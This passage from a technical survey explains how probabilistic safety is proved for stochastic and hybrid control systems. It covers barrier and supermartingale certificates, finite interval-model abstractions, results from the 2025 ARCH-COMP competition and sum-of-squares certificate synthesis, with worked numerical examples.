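Raising the coefficient in the exponent from 50 to 100 fails by itself, because $V = e^{100x^2}$ gives $GV = V$, which is enormous near the harm set. Letting the certificate shrink over time cancels this growth, and $GV$ is exactly 0 for $V = e^{-t}e^{100x^2}$. The smallest value of this $V$ on the harm set up to time 10 is $e^{-10}e^{100} = e^{90}$, so the bound is $e^{-90}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-40}$. The true probability is a few times $10^{-42}$ by a standard approximation for rare exits.

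Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, proves that time-dependent certificates can come as close to the truth as anyone wants. Here $v(x,t)$ is an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within the next $t$ units of time, and $L$ is the generator without its time derivative. The conditions are

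$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial t} - Lv \ge 0, \qquad v \ge 1 \text{ on the boundary}, \qquad v(x,0) \ge 0, \qquad v(x,T) \le \varepsilon \text{ on } X_0 .$$

Any such $v$ proves that the probability of harm is at most $\varepsilon$. Conversely, if this probability is strictly below $\varepsilon$ from every starting point, some polynomial $v$ satisfies all four conditions. A family of certificates with this converse property is called *complete*.

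The proof of the converse starts from the true exit probability $p(x,t)$, which satisfies the first condition with equality. This function cannot serve directly as a polynomial certificate because it is discontinuous at $t = 0$, where it is 0 inside the safe set and 1 on the boundary. Xue therefore uses $p(x, t+\delta) + \delta e^{\alpha t}$ for a positive $\alpha$ and a small $\delta$. The time shift avoids the discontinuity, and the added term makes every inequality strict. A polynomial close enough to this new function in both value and derivatives therefore satisfies the same inequalities.

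Xue tested the method on plain Brownian motion between −1 and 1, starting within 0.1 of the centre, with a horizon of 1. The true probability of leaving the interval in that time is 0.634. The simple certificate $x^2$ gives an uninformative bound above 1. With polynomial certificates, the method proved upper bounds of 0.8 at degree 4, 0.7 at degree 8 and 0.66 at degree 16. In a two-dimensional example with a true probability of about 0.15, it proved 0.3 at degree 4 and 0.16 at degree 12.

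Completeness is consistent with the earlier result that no algorithm can decide safety for every hybrid system. That result encodes a computer in a hybrid automaton, which requires exact, noiseless motion, whereas Xue's theorem assumes noise in every direction throughout a bounded safe set with a smooth boundary. The theorem also gives no bound on the required degree. If the claim is false, as with a threshold of 0.63 in the Brownian example, a program can keep trying higher degrees without ever establishing whether it fails because the claim is false or because the degree is still too low.

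Both restrictions matter for robots. In many mechanical models the noise acts on speed but not directly on position, so the condition on noise fails. High-degree polynomials also require much more computation as state variables are added. A polynomial of degree 16 in time and one state variable has 153 coefficients, but one in time and six state variables has 245,157.

### Models with jumps

In a stochastic hybrid system, the certificate $V(q,x)$ depends on the mode $q$ as well as the continuous state $x$. A random jump occurs at some rate $\lambda(q,x)$, and the generator gains a term for the average change in $V$ that it causes:

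$$\lambda(q,x)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[V(\text{state after the jump})] - V(q,x)\bigr).$$

For example, suppose that the drift in $dX = -X\,dt + 0.1\,dW$ comes from a controller that breaks down at a rate of 0.001 per unit of time. After a breakdown only the noise remains. The following certificate covers both modes over the horizon of 10:

$$V(\text{working}) = \frac{e^{50x^2}}{e^{50}} + 0.0005\,x^2, \qquad V(\text{broken}) = x^2 + 0.01\,(10 - t).$$

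Both are at least 1 where $|x| \ge 1$. In the broken mode, noise raises $x^2$ at an average rate of 0.01 and the second term falls at the same rate, so $GV = 0$. In the working mode, the jump term is at most $0.001x^2 + 0.0001$. The drift and noise contribute at most $-0.001x^2 + 0.000005$, plus a negligible amount from the exponential. The $x^2$ terms cancel, leaving $c \approx 0.000105$ and a bound of about 0.1%. The probability of a breakdown is about 1%, so the certificate proves that most breakdowns do no harm within the horizon.

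Other jumps are forced, as when a thermostat switches the heater on at exactly 19 °C. A forced jump has no rate, so the generator does not include it, and the checker must confirm separately that $V$ does not rise on average at the jump. Otherwise, $V$ could fall by 0.1 while the heater is off, fall by 0.1 while it is on, and rise by 0.2 at every switch. The generator would be negative in both modes, but $V$ would rise by 0.2 over each on-off cycle. If the model allows at most $n$ forced jumps before $T$, the engineer can let each one raise $V$ by up to $r$ by adding $nr$ to the numerator of the bound.

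The model must also rule out infinitely many jumps in a finite time. A ball that loses a fixed share of its speed at each bounce breaks this rule, because the time between bounces shrinks so fast that infinitely many bounces fit into a finite time. Wisniewski and colleagues (2020), in *p Safe analysis of stochastic hybrid processes*, note that the generator of a stochastic hybrid process may apply only to a restricted set of functions. A polynomial that works in each mode separately may therefore not be a valid certificate for the whole system. *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) notes that earlier barrier methods for switched systems gave bounds for an unlimited horizon, but only if $V$ was a true supermartingale.

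### Harm between two readings

A discrete-time model that moves from one sensor reading to the next can miss harm, because a path can cross into the harm set and return between two readings. Suppose $X$ has noise of size 0.1 and no drift, a sensor reads it every 0.1 seconds, and two successive readings are both 0.05 below the limit. The probability that the path crossed the limit in between is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%.

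The calculation uses a reflection. Take any path that touches the limit and ends 0.05 below it, and flip the part after the first touch. The flipped path ends 0.05 above the limit, and it is just as likely, because the noise has no preferred direction. The probability of a crossing is therefore the likelihood of a net movement of 0.1 divided by the likelihood of a net movement of 0. Over 0.1 seconds the movement has a normal distribution with variance $0.1^2 \times 0.1 = 0.001$, which gives

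$$\exp\left(-\frac{0.1^2}{2 \times 0.001}\right) = e^{-5}.$$

If 100 consecutive intervals looked like this, there would be about a 49% probability that the path crossed the limit in at least one of them, even though every reading showed a safe state.

An engineer can extend the discrete-time proof to the whole path by adding a margin. For this noise, the probability that $X$ moves by more than 0.2 within one interval is about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. The engineer bounds the probability that any of the 101 readings exceeds the limit minus 0.2, then adds $5 \times 10^{-8}$ for the 100 intervals between them. With this margin, the system can no longer use the last 0.2 of its safe range.

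The discrete-time model may also have the wrong dynamics. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) compares the process $dX = -\tfrac{1}{2}X\,dt + dW$ with its simplest discrete version, which subtracts half of $x$ at each step. After one unit of time, the mean is 50% of the starting value in the discrete version and 61% in the continuous one. A certificate for the discrete version doesn't prove anything about the continuous process without a bound on the difference between them.

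### Reaching a target and staying there

Neustroev and colleagues give a rule for a stronger claim than reach-avoid. The system must reach a target without harm and then stay in the target. The function $V$ resembles a landscape in which the harm set is high ground and the target contains the bottom of a valley. With example numbers, and leaving out the dependence on time, the conditions are:

- $V$ is never negative.
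- $V$ is at most 1 at every allowed starting point.
- $V$ is at least 20 on the harm set.
- Outside the target, wherever $V$ is at most 20, $GV$ is below some fixed negative number $-\zeta$.
- The target contains the whole region where $V$ is at most 0.5.
- Inside the target, wherever $V$ is between 0.01 and 20, $GV$ is also below a fixed negative number.

By Ville's inequality, $V$ rises from 1 to 20 with probability at most 1/20. Because $V$ falls at an average rate of at least $\zeta$ and cannot go below 0, the expected time until the system reaches the target or $V$ reaches 20 is at most $1/\zeta$. The system therefore reaches the target without harm with probability at least 95%. The rule then gives a probability of at least $1 - 0.01/0.5 = 98\%$ that it stays there.

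The claim about staying needs care because the conditions do not restrict $GV$ where $V$ is below 0.01. If noise repeatedly pushes the system up out of this region, the system gets a new chance to escape each time. For example, the process $dX = -X\,dt + 0.1\,dW$ with $V = x^2$ meets the last condition between the levels 0.01 and 1. The rule would therefore give a 99% chance of staying between −1 and 1 forever. But the process eventually leaves that range with probability 1, after a wait of the order of $10^{42}$ time units.

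Neustroev and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that both drift and noise vanish at the system's resting point. But one of their two test systems, an inverted pendulum balanced by a neural network, has noise of constant size on its angular velocity, so its true probability of staying in the target forever is zero. This does not affect the argument about reaching the target. If $GV \le 0$ were also required at the bottom, the staying bound would follow directly from Ville's inequality.

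Their other test system has noise proportional to the state, so it can settle completely. Such noise can also stabilise a system. The process $dX = 0.4X\,dt + \sigma X\,dW$ grows exponentially without noise but shrinks to zero if $\sigma$ is above about 0.89. A certificate without the second-derivative term in the generator would not capture this effect.

### Which reach-avoid conditions are tightest

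*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several rules for proving that a discrete-time system reaches a target before it leaves the safe set. The rules differ in how much they assume and in how close their proven bounds can come to the true probability.

Suppose a drone has a 90% chance of reaching its landing pad before it leaves the permitted airspace, but nobody secures it after it lands, and the wind eventually blows it out of that airspace. One common proof rule uses two functions. The first bounds the probability that the drone ever leaves the airspace, and the second proves that it cannot hover forever without landing. The probability of leaving is 1 here, so the rule can only prove that the probability of success is at least 0.

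A rule with a single function $v$ avoids the problem. It requires $v$ to be at most 1 on the target, at most 0 outside the safe set and, in every other state, at most its expected value after one step. Setting $v = 0.9$ at the start, 1 on the pad and 0 outside the airspace proves the full 90%. Cao and colleagues show that a single function can always prove a bound at least as strong as any the pair can prove.

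The single-function rule is valid only if the system cannot stay in the safe set forever without reaching the target. Otherwise $v = 1$ could satisfy every inequality for a drone that hovers in one place and never reaches the target. Lower bounds in finite models had the same problem, which the ranking function ruled out. If the system cannot stay in the safe set forever without reaching the target, the rule is also complete, because the exact success probability satisfies its inequalities.

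Two further rules require $V$ to fall by a fixed amount, or by a fixed proportion, at each step until the system reaches the target. They also assume a set that the system never leaves, whatever the disturbance. No bounded set has this property under additive Gaussian noise, so an engineer must either truncate the noise, which changes the model, or find a $V$ that works on an unbounded region.

### Requirements over infinite runs

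As in finite models, certificates for ω-regular requirements apply to the system combined with an automaton. A requirement such as "after every low-battery warning, the robot eventually recharges" takes the form of one or more *Streett pairs* $(A,B)$, each requiring that if the system visits $A$ infinitely often, it also visits $B$ infinitely often. For the robot, $A$ is the set of states with an unanswered warning and $B$ is the set of states in which it recharges.

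*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) uses a *Streett supermartingale*, a nonnegative function $W$. On average, $W$ falls by at least a fixed amount at each visit to $A$ outside $B$, and it may rise only in $B$. If the robot kept having unanswered warnings and stopped recharging, $W$ would have to keep falling by at least that amount on average, which is impossible for a nonnegative function. The paper also shows that, with suitable rewards, the value function from reinforcement learning contains such a certificate, which suggests using reinforcement learning to search for one.

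This rule cannot prove some requirements that are true. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a casino that gives each gambler $1 and lends without limit. The coin is fair while the gambler is solvent and slightly unfair while the gambler is in debt. If the chance of winning in debt is 45%, a gambler who is $1 in debt has about an 18% chance of never becoming solvent again, so every gambler ends up in debt forever with probability 1. A Streett supermartingale for this requirement would have to fall by a fixed amount at every solvent step, which would make the expected time for a solvent gambler to fall into debt finite. With a fair coin that expected time is infinite, so no such supermartingale exists.

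Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, whose work ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme partly funded, solved this by proving separately that the system almost surely settles into suitable regions and that it stays in them. Their rules for the first proof do not require the certificate's expected value to fall by a fixed amount. The certificates are complete for requirements that hold with probability 1. For other requirements, they can come within any chosen error of the true probability.

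These results cover discrete time and at most countably many states, such as whole-number amounts of money, so they do not cover SDEs. Xue's theorem provides completeness for finite-horizon safety in continuous time, under its assumptions about noise. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) treats reach-avoid claims in discrete time.

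### A published guarantee that was false

A *control barrier function* $h$ is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and the controller chooses actions that keep $h$ from falling too fast. Without noise, a system that starts inside the safe set stays there if the controller chooses an action with $dh/dt \ge -h$ in each state, because then $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-t}$, which is always positive.

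Andrew Clark's *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) extended this to SDEs by requiring $Gh \ge -h$, and stated that the system then stays safe forever with probability 1. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (2023), which Clark wrote with So and Fan, showed that this theorem is false and listed five later works that rely on it.

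Their counterexample is Brownian motion with no control, where the safe set is $x \ge 0$ and $h(x) = x$. The generator gives $Gh = 0$, which is at least $-x$ in every safe state, so the condition holds. But Brownian motion eventually leaves the safe set. Starting from 1, it does so within one unit of time with a probability of about 32%.

The condition limits only the average change in $h$. Over a short time $\Delta$, drift moves the state by an amount proportional to $\Delta$, and noise moves it by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta}$, which is much larger. Noise can therefore carry a system near the boundary across it before a modest drift has much effect.

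The mistaken proof divided time into intervals that ended whenever $h$ crossed a chosen level, and showed by induction that the system was safe in each one. But when Brownian motion crosses a level, it crosses it again infinitely often within any length of time afterwards, however short. All the intervals after the first therefore have length zero, and the induction doesn't cover any time after the first crossing.

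So and colleagues also found a condition that does guarantee safety. It uses a *reciprocal* barrier function, such as $1/h$, which becomes infinite at the boundary. Clark's theorem for these functions relied on the same type of induction, but So and colleagues proved it in another way. If $\mu$ is the drift of $h$ and $\sigma$ the size of its noise, the condition for $1/h$ is

$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{h} \ge -h^2\,\alpha(h),$$

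where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The new term $\sigma^2/h$ forces the drift to grow without limit near the boundary. It must also grow fast enough. If $\mu/\sigma^2$ grows only like $1/\sqrt{h}$ and the noise does not fade, the system still reaches the boundary with positive probability. If $\mu/\sigma^2$ equals $\gamma/h$, the system never reaches the boundary provided that $\gamma$ is at least 1/2.

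No real motor can supply such a drift. Suppose $h$ is a robot's distance from a wall in metres and $\sigma$ is 0.1. The minimum rate is then $\mu = 0.005/h$, so the robot must move away from the wall at 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 cm away, 5 metres per second at 1 mm, and 50 metres per second at 0.1 mm. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) likewise finds that the control inputs must be unbounded at the safety boundary.

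With ordinary motors, the achievable claim is a bound on the probability of harm. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, propose a control barrier function for this purpose. Clark's original condition also gives a bound if $h$ never exceeds some maximum $m$. The condition implies that $e^t h$ does not fall on average before the system leaves the safe set. At time $T$ it is at most $e^T m$ on safe runs, and on the others it is zero at the moment of exit, so

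$$\Pr(\text{safe until } T) \ge \frac{h(x_0)}{m}\,e^{-T}.$$

Even if the system starts where $h$ is highest, this guarantees only a 37% chance of staying safe for one unit of time.

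## Replacing a hybrid model by a finite one with a known error

To use a supermartingale certificate, a person or program must first find a suitable function. *Abstraction* avoids that search by cutting the continuous state space into cells and treating each cell as one state of a finite model. Algorithms for finite models then give a probability of harm for every cell. We must still prove how far that probability can be from the true one. Lavaei and colleagues point out that ordinary numerical methods also use grids, but often without a guaranteed bound on the error.

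### Building the finite model

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) gives an example with one variable. A point starts between −0.25 and 0.25, and each step adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its position. Harm means leaving the range from −1 to 1 within 10 steps. From the worst starting point, the true probability of harm is about 1.2%.

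To build the finite model, a program divides the range into, say, 100 cells of width 0.02 and adds one more state for harm. It picks a representative point in each cell, usually the centre, and computes the probability of moving from there into each of the other cells. From 0.91, for example, the probability of passing 1 at the next step is about 18%. Ten rounds of value iteration then give the probability of harm in the finite model.

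For a hybrid system, the program makes a grid for each mode, so a thermostat with two modes and 100 temperature cells per mode has 200 states. If the policy hasn't been chosen yet, the program repeats the calculation for each action, which produces an MDP. If the actions are continuous, such as heater settings, the program has to divide them into cells too.

### The error from using one point per cell

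The standard error bound comes from a line of work that Alessandro Abate and colleagues began in 2008. Let $t(y\mid x)$ be the probability density of moving from $x$ to $y$ in one step, and suppose that it changes at a rate of at most $K$ as $x$ moves. If $p$ is the true probability of harm and $\hat p$ the one in the finite model, then

$$|p-\hat p| \le T\,\delta\,K\,\operatorname{vol}(S),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $\delta$ the largest distance between two points in the same cell, and $\operatorname{vol}(S)$ the volume of the safe set $S$.

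To see why, let $s_k(x)$ be the probability of staying safe for $k$ steps from $x$. It satisfies

$$s_k(x)=\int_S t(y\mid x)\,s_{k-1}(y)\,dy .$$

Since $s_{k-1}$ is never above 1, two points $x$ and $x'$ in the same cell have safety probabilities that differ by at most

$$\int_S |t(y\mid x)-t(y\mid x')|\,dy \le \delta\,K\,\operatorname{vol}(S).$$

At each step, the finite model replaces the actual state with the cell's representative point, which adds at most this much error. After $T$ steps, the total error is at most $T$ times this per-step bound.

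The bound is often very loose. In the example, $K \approx 24.2$, so cells of width 0.02 give an error bound of $10 \times 0.02 \times 24.2 \times 2 \approx 9.7$, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 97,000 cells. Much of the looseness comes from multiplying the steepest slope of the density by the whole length of the safe range, although the density is almost flat over most of it. For Gaussian noise, one can bound the integral directly. This replaces $K\operatorname{vol}(S)$ with $2/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})\approx 8$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and reduces the number of cells to about 16,000.

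Lavaei and colleagues use a constant of this second kind for their heated room. With cells 0.005 degrees wide and 100 steps, the error is at most 0.19 for a given policy. The corresponding bound on the difference between the best policies in the two models is 8.51, because it also includes the error from dividing the heater settings into cells.

The bound grows without limit as the noise approaches zero, because with very little noise, two points in the same cell can lead to almost entirely different next states. For stable systems, an engineer can bound the distance between trajectories instead of the difference between probabilities. In the same heated room, the temperatures in the original and finite models stay within 0.5 degrees of each other for 100 steps with a probability of at least 98%. The engineer can shrink the safe range by 0.5 degrees at each end, solve the finite model for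 the smaller range, and add 2 percentage points to the resulting probability of harm.

Whichever bound the engineer uses, the finite model has to meet a stricter threshold than the original model. If the specification allows a 1% probability of harm and the error is at most 0.2 percentage points, the probability of harm in the finite model must be at most 0.8%. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) builds this stricter threshold into the search for a policy.

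### Intervals in place of an added error

The finite model can also include the error in its transition probabilities. From the left edge of the cell between 0.90 and 0.92, the probability of passing 1 at the next step is 15.9%, and from the right edge it is 21.2%. The program records the interval from 15.9% to 21.2% instead of the probability at a single point. It does the same for every pair of cells, which gives an *interval Markov chain* or, with actions, an *interval MDP*. The intervals here describe differences between points in a cell, and the original model's probabilities are still exact.

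To bound the probability of harm, the program assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. Suppose a cell can lead to three places:

| Next state | Probability of harm from there | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cell A | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cell B | 0 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.73 |

The program first gives each next state its lowest possible probability, and these add up to 0.8. It then assigns the remaining 0.2 to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits. The bound for the cell is $0.02 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.045$. The true probabilities at every point in the cell lie within the intervals, so the bound holds for the whole cell without a separate error term.

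In the one-variable example, Laurenti and Lahijanian use this method to prove that the probability of harm is at most 25% using cells of width 0.1, and at most 2.5% using cells of width 0.02. The second bound is within about 1.3 percentage points of the true probability with only 100 cells, whereas the added error bound needs thousands. The added bound includes the full error at every step, wherever the point is, while the interval model adds little for uncertainty in the middle of the range, where all the nearby cells are almost equally safe. Laurenti and Lahijanian also prove that the interval bound converges to the true probability as the cells of a uniform grid shrink. Since no term grows in proportion to $T$, the method can also be used for unlimited horizons.

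Intervals still allow some behaviour that is impossible in the original system. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example in which the noise falls into one of five ranges, each with probability 1/5. From one cell, noise in the first range leads to cell 1 or 2, noise in the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to cell 5 or 6. The probability of reaching cell 1 is therefore at most 1/5, and the probability of reaching cell 2 is at most 2/5. If these two cells are harmful, the interval model adds the two limits and bounds the probability of harm at 3/5. But only the first two noise ranges can lead to either cell, so the true probability is at most 2/5.

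Their remedy is a *set-valued MDP*, which assigns a probability of exactly 1/5 to each pair of cells and assumes the worse cell within each pair. They prove that, with the same cells and noise ranges, this is never looser than the interval model. Solving it doesn't require linear programming, although storing the sets can take more memory.

### When the original model runs in continuous time

A finite model of this kind moves in steps, so for an SDE the engineer first chooses a step length. The program must then bound the probability of every move during one step, from every point in each cell. For linear equations with constant noise, the state after one step has a Gaussian distribution with a known formula. Most nonlinear equations have no such formula, so each probability needs a proved bound.

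The engineer must also account for harm between steps. Suppose the noise in the one-variable example acts continuously, with the same total strength per step. The probability of leaving the range at some moment is then about 1.8%, compared with 1.2% for being outside it at the end of some step. With a fine enough grid, the engineer could prove a bound of 1.3% for the sampled process, but that bound would be false for the continuous one.

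One solution is to count a step as harmful if the path touches the harm set at any time during the step. For noise without drift, the probability of touching a limit during a step is exactly twice the probability of being beyond it at the end. With drift or several variables, a barrier certificate over the step can bound the probability of touching the harm set. The upper bounds on moves to safe cells remain valid, but the lower bounds have to fall by the additional probability of harm.

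Linear systems allow another way to cover all the starting points in a cell. If two trajectories have the same noise and control input, subtracting one from the other cancels the noise, so they differ only because of where they started. In a quadcopter example, *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) uses this to find a radius $r$ that limits how far such trajectories drift apart during a whole step. If the engineer widens the harm set by $r$, studying the path from the centre of each cell is enough.

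*Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems* (2023) notes that calculating the distribution of the state at each moment is not enough, because the safety claim concerns whole paths.

### The number of cells

With cells of width 0.01, the range from −1 to 1 needs 200 cells per variable. The total is $200^n$ for $n$ variables:

| Variables | Cells |
|---|---|
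| 2 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 8 million |
| 4 | 1.6 billion |
| 6 | 64 trillion |

Certification in Storm usually timed out above ten million states, and the verified solver's largest test models had about 100 million. Three variables are therefore feasible at this width, but four give 16 times as many states as the largest of those models, and six give 640,000 times as many. A drone model usually has at least six variables, for position and velocity in three dimensions.

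Memory can run out even earlier. With 40,000 cells there are 1.6 billion pairs, and storing two eight-byte numbers for each pair takes about 26 gigabytes per action. Programs can save space by leaving out impossible moves or by recalculating probabilities as needed.

### Results from the 2025 competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition between verification tools. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the results for stochastic models. The table shows some of them, each with the highest probability of success that the tool proved from any cell.

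| Tool | Problem | Variables | Cells | Time | Proved success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntervalMDP.jl | Robot reaches a target | 2 | 441 | 4.5 seconds | 99.99% |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Oscillator stays in range | 2 | 2,500 | 21 seconds | 47% |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Anaesthesia stays in range | 3 | 4,800 | 1 second | 99.98% |
| IMPaCT | Vehicle reaches a target safely | 3 | 7,938 | 52 minutes | Not stated |
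| IntervalMDP.jl | Building stays in range | 4 | 1,225 | 0.2 seconds | 8% |
| SySCoRe | Building stays in range | 4, reduced to 2 | 4 million | 40 seconds | 97% |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Building stays in range | 7 | 4.9 million | 2.2 hours | Almost 0 |
| SySCoRe | Building stays in range | 7, reduced to 2 | 9 million | 71 seconds | 97% |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Vehicle reaches a target | 7 | 157,500 | 31 hours | 0 |

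The result for the best cell can make the bounds look better than they are overall. For the anaesthesia problem, the proved probability averaged only 34% over all cells, and the gap between the upper and lower bounds averaged 66 percentage points.

IMPaCT took about 52 minutes, of which it spent about 49 computing the intervals and less than three solving the resulting model. AMYTISS, which builds ordinary MDPs without intervals, took under six minutes on a vehicle problem of the same size and reported a success probability of about 99%. This probability is for the finite model, so a proof would still have to subtract the error. The older tools FAUST² and StocHy took part in earlier years but had no new results in 2025.

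For the seven-variable vehicle, 31 hours of computation could not guarantee success from any starting point, because the tool judges each cell by its worst point and no cell lay entirely inside the target. A grid whose edges line up with the target would at least avoid this problem.

SySCoRe did much better on the buildings because it first replaced each model with a two-variable one and bounded the difference between them. This reduction suits the buildings because SySCoRe's specification concerned the temperature of a single zone. The comparison with IntervalMDP.jl is not exact, since its specification also required the other variables to stay in range, and Abate and colleagues report that implementations use different equations for the seven-variable building.

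### Using fewer cells

*Adaptive refinement* starts with a coarse grid. The program computes an upper and a lower bound for each cell, splits only the cells that contribute most to the gap between the bounds, and solves the model again. Lavaei and colleagues describe several such methods, some of which adapt the shape of the grid to the system's motion.

Refining only the difficult region can greatly reduce the number of cells when that region is small. With four variables, each ranging from −1 to 1, a grid of width 0.1 has 160,000 cells. Refining 1% of them to a width of 0.01 adds about 16 million cells, compared with 1.6 billion for a fine grid everywhere. With six variables, refining 1% of the cells still adds about 640 billion. The difficult region also tends to take up more of the space as variables are added. The points within 0.1 of the boundary make up 19% of a square with sides from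 −1 to 1, but 47% of the six-dimensional cube. If all of these points need small cells, local refinement reduces the number of cells by only about half. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, finds that current algorithms either build small models slowly or large ones quickly.

Another approach is to exploit the system's structure. A room's temperature may depend only on that room and its neighbours, so a program can store a small table for each room instead of one huge table for the whole building. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (2015) gives an error bound with separate terms for each variable, so software can grid the variables in parallel. IntervalMDP.jl uses a similar decomposition. Its model of a seven-variable building took up 781 megabytes, while a full table of intervals for the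 same 4.9 million cells would need nearly 400 terabytes per action. But the solver still had to calculate a value for every cell, and the final bound was useless.

An engineer can avoid the joint grid by verifying each part separately under assumptions about the others. Suppose six connected rooms must all stay in their temperature ranges with a probability of at least 99%. For each room, the engineer proves that the probability of leaving its range is at most one sixth of 1%, however the neighbouring temperatures vary within their own ranges. These assumptions all hold until the first room leaves its range, so the six bounds can be added, and the probability that any room leaves its range is at most 1%. With each range divided into 200 cells, this takes six 200-cell models instead of one with 64 trillion cells. But each proof must allow for the worst behaviour of the neighbours, which may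 be far worse than anything likely.

When a system has many identical parts, its finite model can also be made smaller by merging equivalent states. Lavaei and colleagues describe how researchers built a small finite model of each appliance in a large group of thermostatically controlled appliances, combined the models, and merged the equivalent states. Power companies can use the resulting model to plan energy use.

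### Abstraction compared with supermartingales

Laurenti and Lahijanian tested both methods on the one-variable example:

| Method | Proved bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Polynomial barrier, degree 2 | 99.9% |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 4 | 17.3% |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 12 or 16 | 16.1% |
| Neural network barrier | 19.8% |
| Interval model, cells of width 0.1 | 24.9% |
| Interval model, cells of width 0.02 | 2.5% |
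| True probability | 1.2% |

Increasing the degree from 12 to 16 did not help, because these barriers all use a single limit on expected growth and add it to the bound at every step. Certificates that depend on time, such as Xue's, don't have this restriction. A solved interval model contains such a certificate in its table, which gives a bound for each cell and each number of remaining steps. Like the docking robot's table, it is a supermartingale, and constructing it doesn't require guessing a suitable function. A checker can test the table cell by cell, but also needs proof that the intervals hold for every point in each cell.

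A quadratic polynomial in six variables has only 28 coefficients, whereas the grid above has 64 trillion cells. So when a simple function gives a good enough bound, a supermartingale can work in dimensions too high for a grid. Laurenti and Lahijanian caution that barrier methods also become much harder as variables are added. For example, proving that a neural network satisfies the inequalities can take exponential time.

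In the 2025 competition, the barrier tool PRoTECT took between 0.1 and 32 seconds on problems with one to four variables, but for one of them, either the printed problem or the reported result must be wrong. For this three-variable problem, PRoTECT reported a probability of at least 75% of staying between −10.1 and 10.1 for five steps, from any start between −10 and 10. Under the printed equations, however, if all three variables start at 10, the first moves to about 11 in one step, so the system almost certainly leaves the allowed range on the first step.

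## Finding a certificate and proving its inequalities everywhere

Using a supermartingale certificate requires finding a suitable function and proving that it satisfies the required inequalities at every state, but it doesn't require a grid of the whole state space. Samples alone can't prove the inequalities, because a function can satisfy them at a million points and fail between those points. Sampling can still find a promising function with little computation, so many tools use one program to fit a candidate function to samples and another to check the inequalities at every state.

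### The propose-and-refute loop

The standard version is *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced for writing software. As Abate describes it, a *learner* picks a function that satisfies the conditions at a finite set of states. A *verifier* then searches the whole region for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the set and picks a new function. If the verifier proves no such state exists, the function is a certificate.

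Take again the process $dX = -X\,dt + 0.1\,dW$, where harm occurs if $|X|$ reaches 1 within 10 time units. Suppose the learner considers functions $V = e^{kx^2}$ and requires $GV \le 1$ between −1 and 1. For these functions,

$$GV = \bigl(0.01k - (2k - 0.02k^2)\,x^2\bigr)\,e^{kx^2}.$$

A larger $k$ gives a better bound, so the learner picks the largest multiple of 10 that passes at its test states, initially 0, 0.5 and 1. The value 100 fails at 0.5, so the learner proposes 90.

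| Round | Proposed $k$ | State where the condition fails | $GV$ there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.1 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 70 | None | |

The third function proves that the probability of harm is at most $(1 + 10)/e^{70}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-30}$.

The learner can also be a neural network trained with a loss that adds up the violations at the sampled states. Abate and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, rewarding a policy for each visit to a desired state, such as a robot's charging station. The value function then rises on average as the robot gets closer to the charger, so subtracting it from the highest possible total reward gives a function that falls on average. They tested this on small grid worlds, where they could compute the value function exactly. In a larger system the learned values would be approximate, and a verifier would have to check them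 like any other guess.

The loop may never end, perhaps because no function of the chosen form works or because each repair causes a failure somewhere else. The verifier may also be unable to determine whether the inequalities hold, and how often that happens depends on its method.

### Sums of squares

If the drift, the noise and the certificate are all polynomials, each condition requires some polynomial never to be negative. A simple proof is to write the polynomial as a sum of squares. For the same process and $V = x^4$, the generator gives $GV = -4x^4 + 0.06x^2$. To prove that $GV$ is at most 0.000225, note that

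$$0.000225 - GV = 4x^4 - 0.06x^2 + 0.000225 = (2x^2 - 0.015)^2 .$$

The bound on the probability of harm is therefore $10 \times 0.000225$, or about 0.2%, compared with 10% for $V = x^2$.

Software finds such decompositions by writing the polynomial as $z^{\top}Qz$, where $z$ is a list of monomials such as $1, x, x^2$, and $Q$ is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some choice of $Q$ is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that $z^{\top}Qz$ is never negative for any numbers in $z$. The user supplies the polynomial equations, the initial and harm sets as polynomial inequalities, and a maximum degree. *Semidefinite programming* then finds the coefficients of $V$ and the matrices together, so this method doesn't need repeated guesses. If the policy is also unknown, unknowns multiply each other, which makes the problem much harder.

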